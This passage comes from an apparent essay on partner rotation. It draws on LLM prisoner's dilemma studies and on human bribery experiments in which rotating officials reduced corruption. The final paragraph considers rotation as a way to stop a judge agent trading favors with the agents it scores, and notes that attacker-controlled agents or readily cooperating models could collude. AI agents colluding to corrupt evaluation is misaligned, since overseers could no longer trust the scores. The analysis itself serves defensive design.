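People cooperated less with random links in both networks, while the agents cooperated less in one and more in the other. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) also found no consistent drop in cooperation among five small models in its shuffled condition. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions, Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50%. This is weak evidence about rotation, because in the shuffled condition the opponent had no memory and the model did not see the opponent's past choices.

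Models that cooperate with everyone may do so because of their training rather than because they expect anything in return. If a company's agents all work toward the same goal, rotation probably reduces cooperation only slightly. The loss could matter more in an open marketplace, where agents work for different owners and may be able to gain at one another's expense.

### Rotation against bribery

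Corruption also depends on trust between partners. In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in offices vulnerable to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory and appeared in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

Each round paired a player acting as a firm with one acting as a public official. The firm could offer a bribe of up to nine points, which the experimenters tripled if the official accepted it. The official then chose between an honest decision and a corrupt one that helped the firm but took three points from each of the 16 other participants. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

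Suppose the firm pays a bribe of six points. If the official then decides in the firm's favor, both end the round with 48 points, compared with 36 each if there is no bribe and the official decides honestly. But the official earns 54 by keeping the bribe and deciding honestly, which leaves the firm with 28. An official who will meet the same firm again may give up the extra six points to receive more bribes later. Rotation removes this reason because the official expects a different firm next time.

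Over 30 rounds, random pairing reduced the average bribe by 44% and the share of corrupt decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms offered less, and officials who received an offer reciprocated less often. Each firm met only three different officials, but the participants did not know this, so the effect may depend partly on whether people believe they will meet again.

Later experiments mostly found that rotation made officials less corrupt, but their results for firms differed. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favors less often when partners changed, and German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favors. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials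 accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

Abbink's experiment did not include the drawbacks of rotation. He notes that real officials need time to learn each new job, more training and perhaps higher pay. Customs administrations accept these drawbacks when they regularly move officials between offices, a practice that U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* reviews. European Union law makes the same trade-off for auditors. It generally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years so that the auditor does not become too close to the client, but a new firm initially knows less about the company's accounts.

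Rotation could similarly discourage a judge agent from trading favors with the agents whose work it scores. It would do little against agents controlled by one attacker, because they follow the same instructions and do not need to build trust. It is also uncertain whether independent language-model agents would respond as people do. If a model cooperates as readily with strangers as with familiar partners, it may also collude as readily with strangers.
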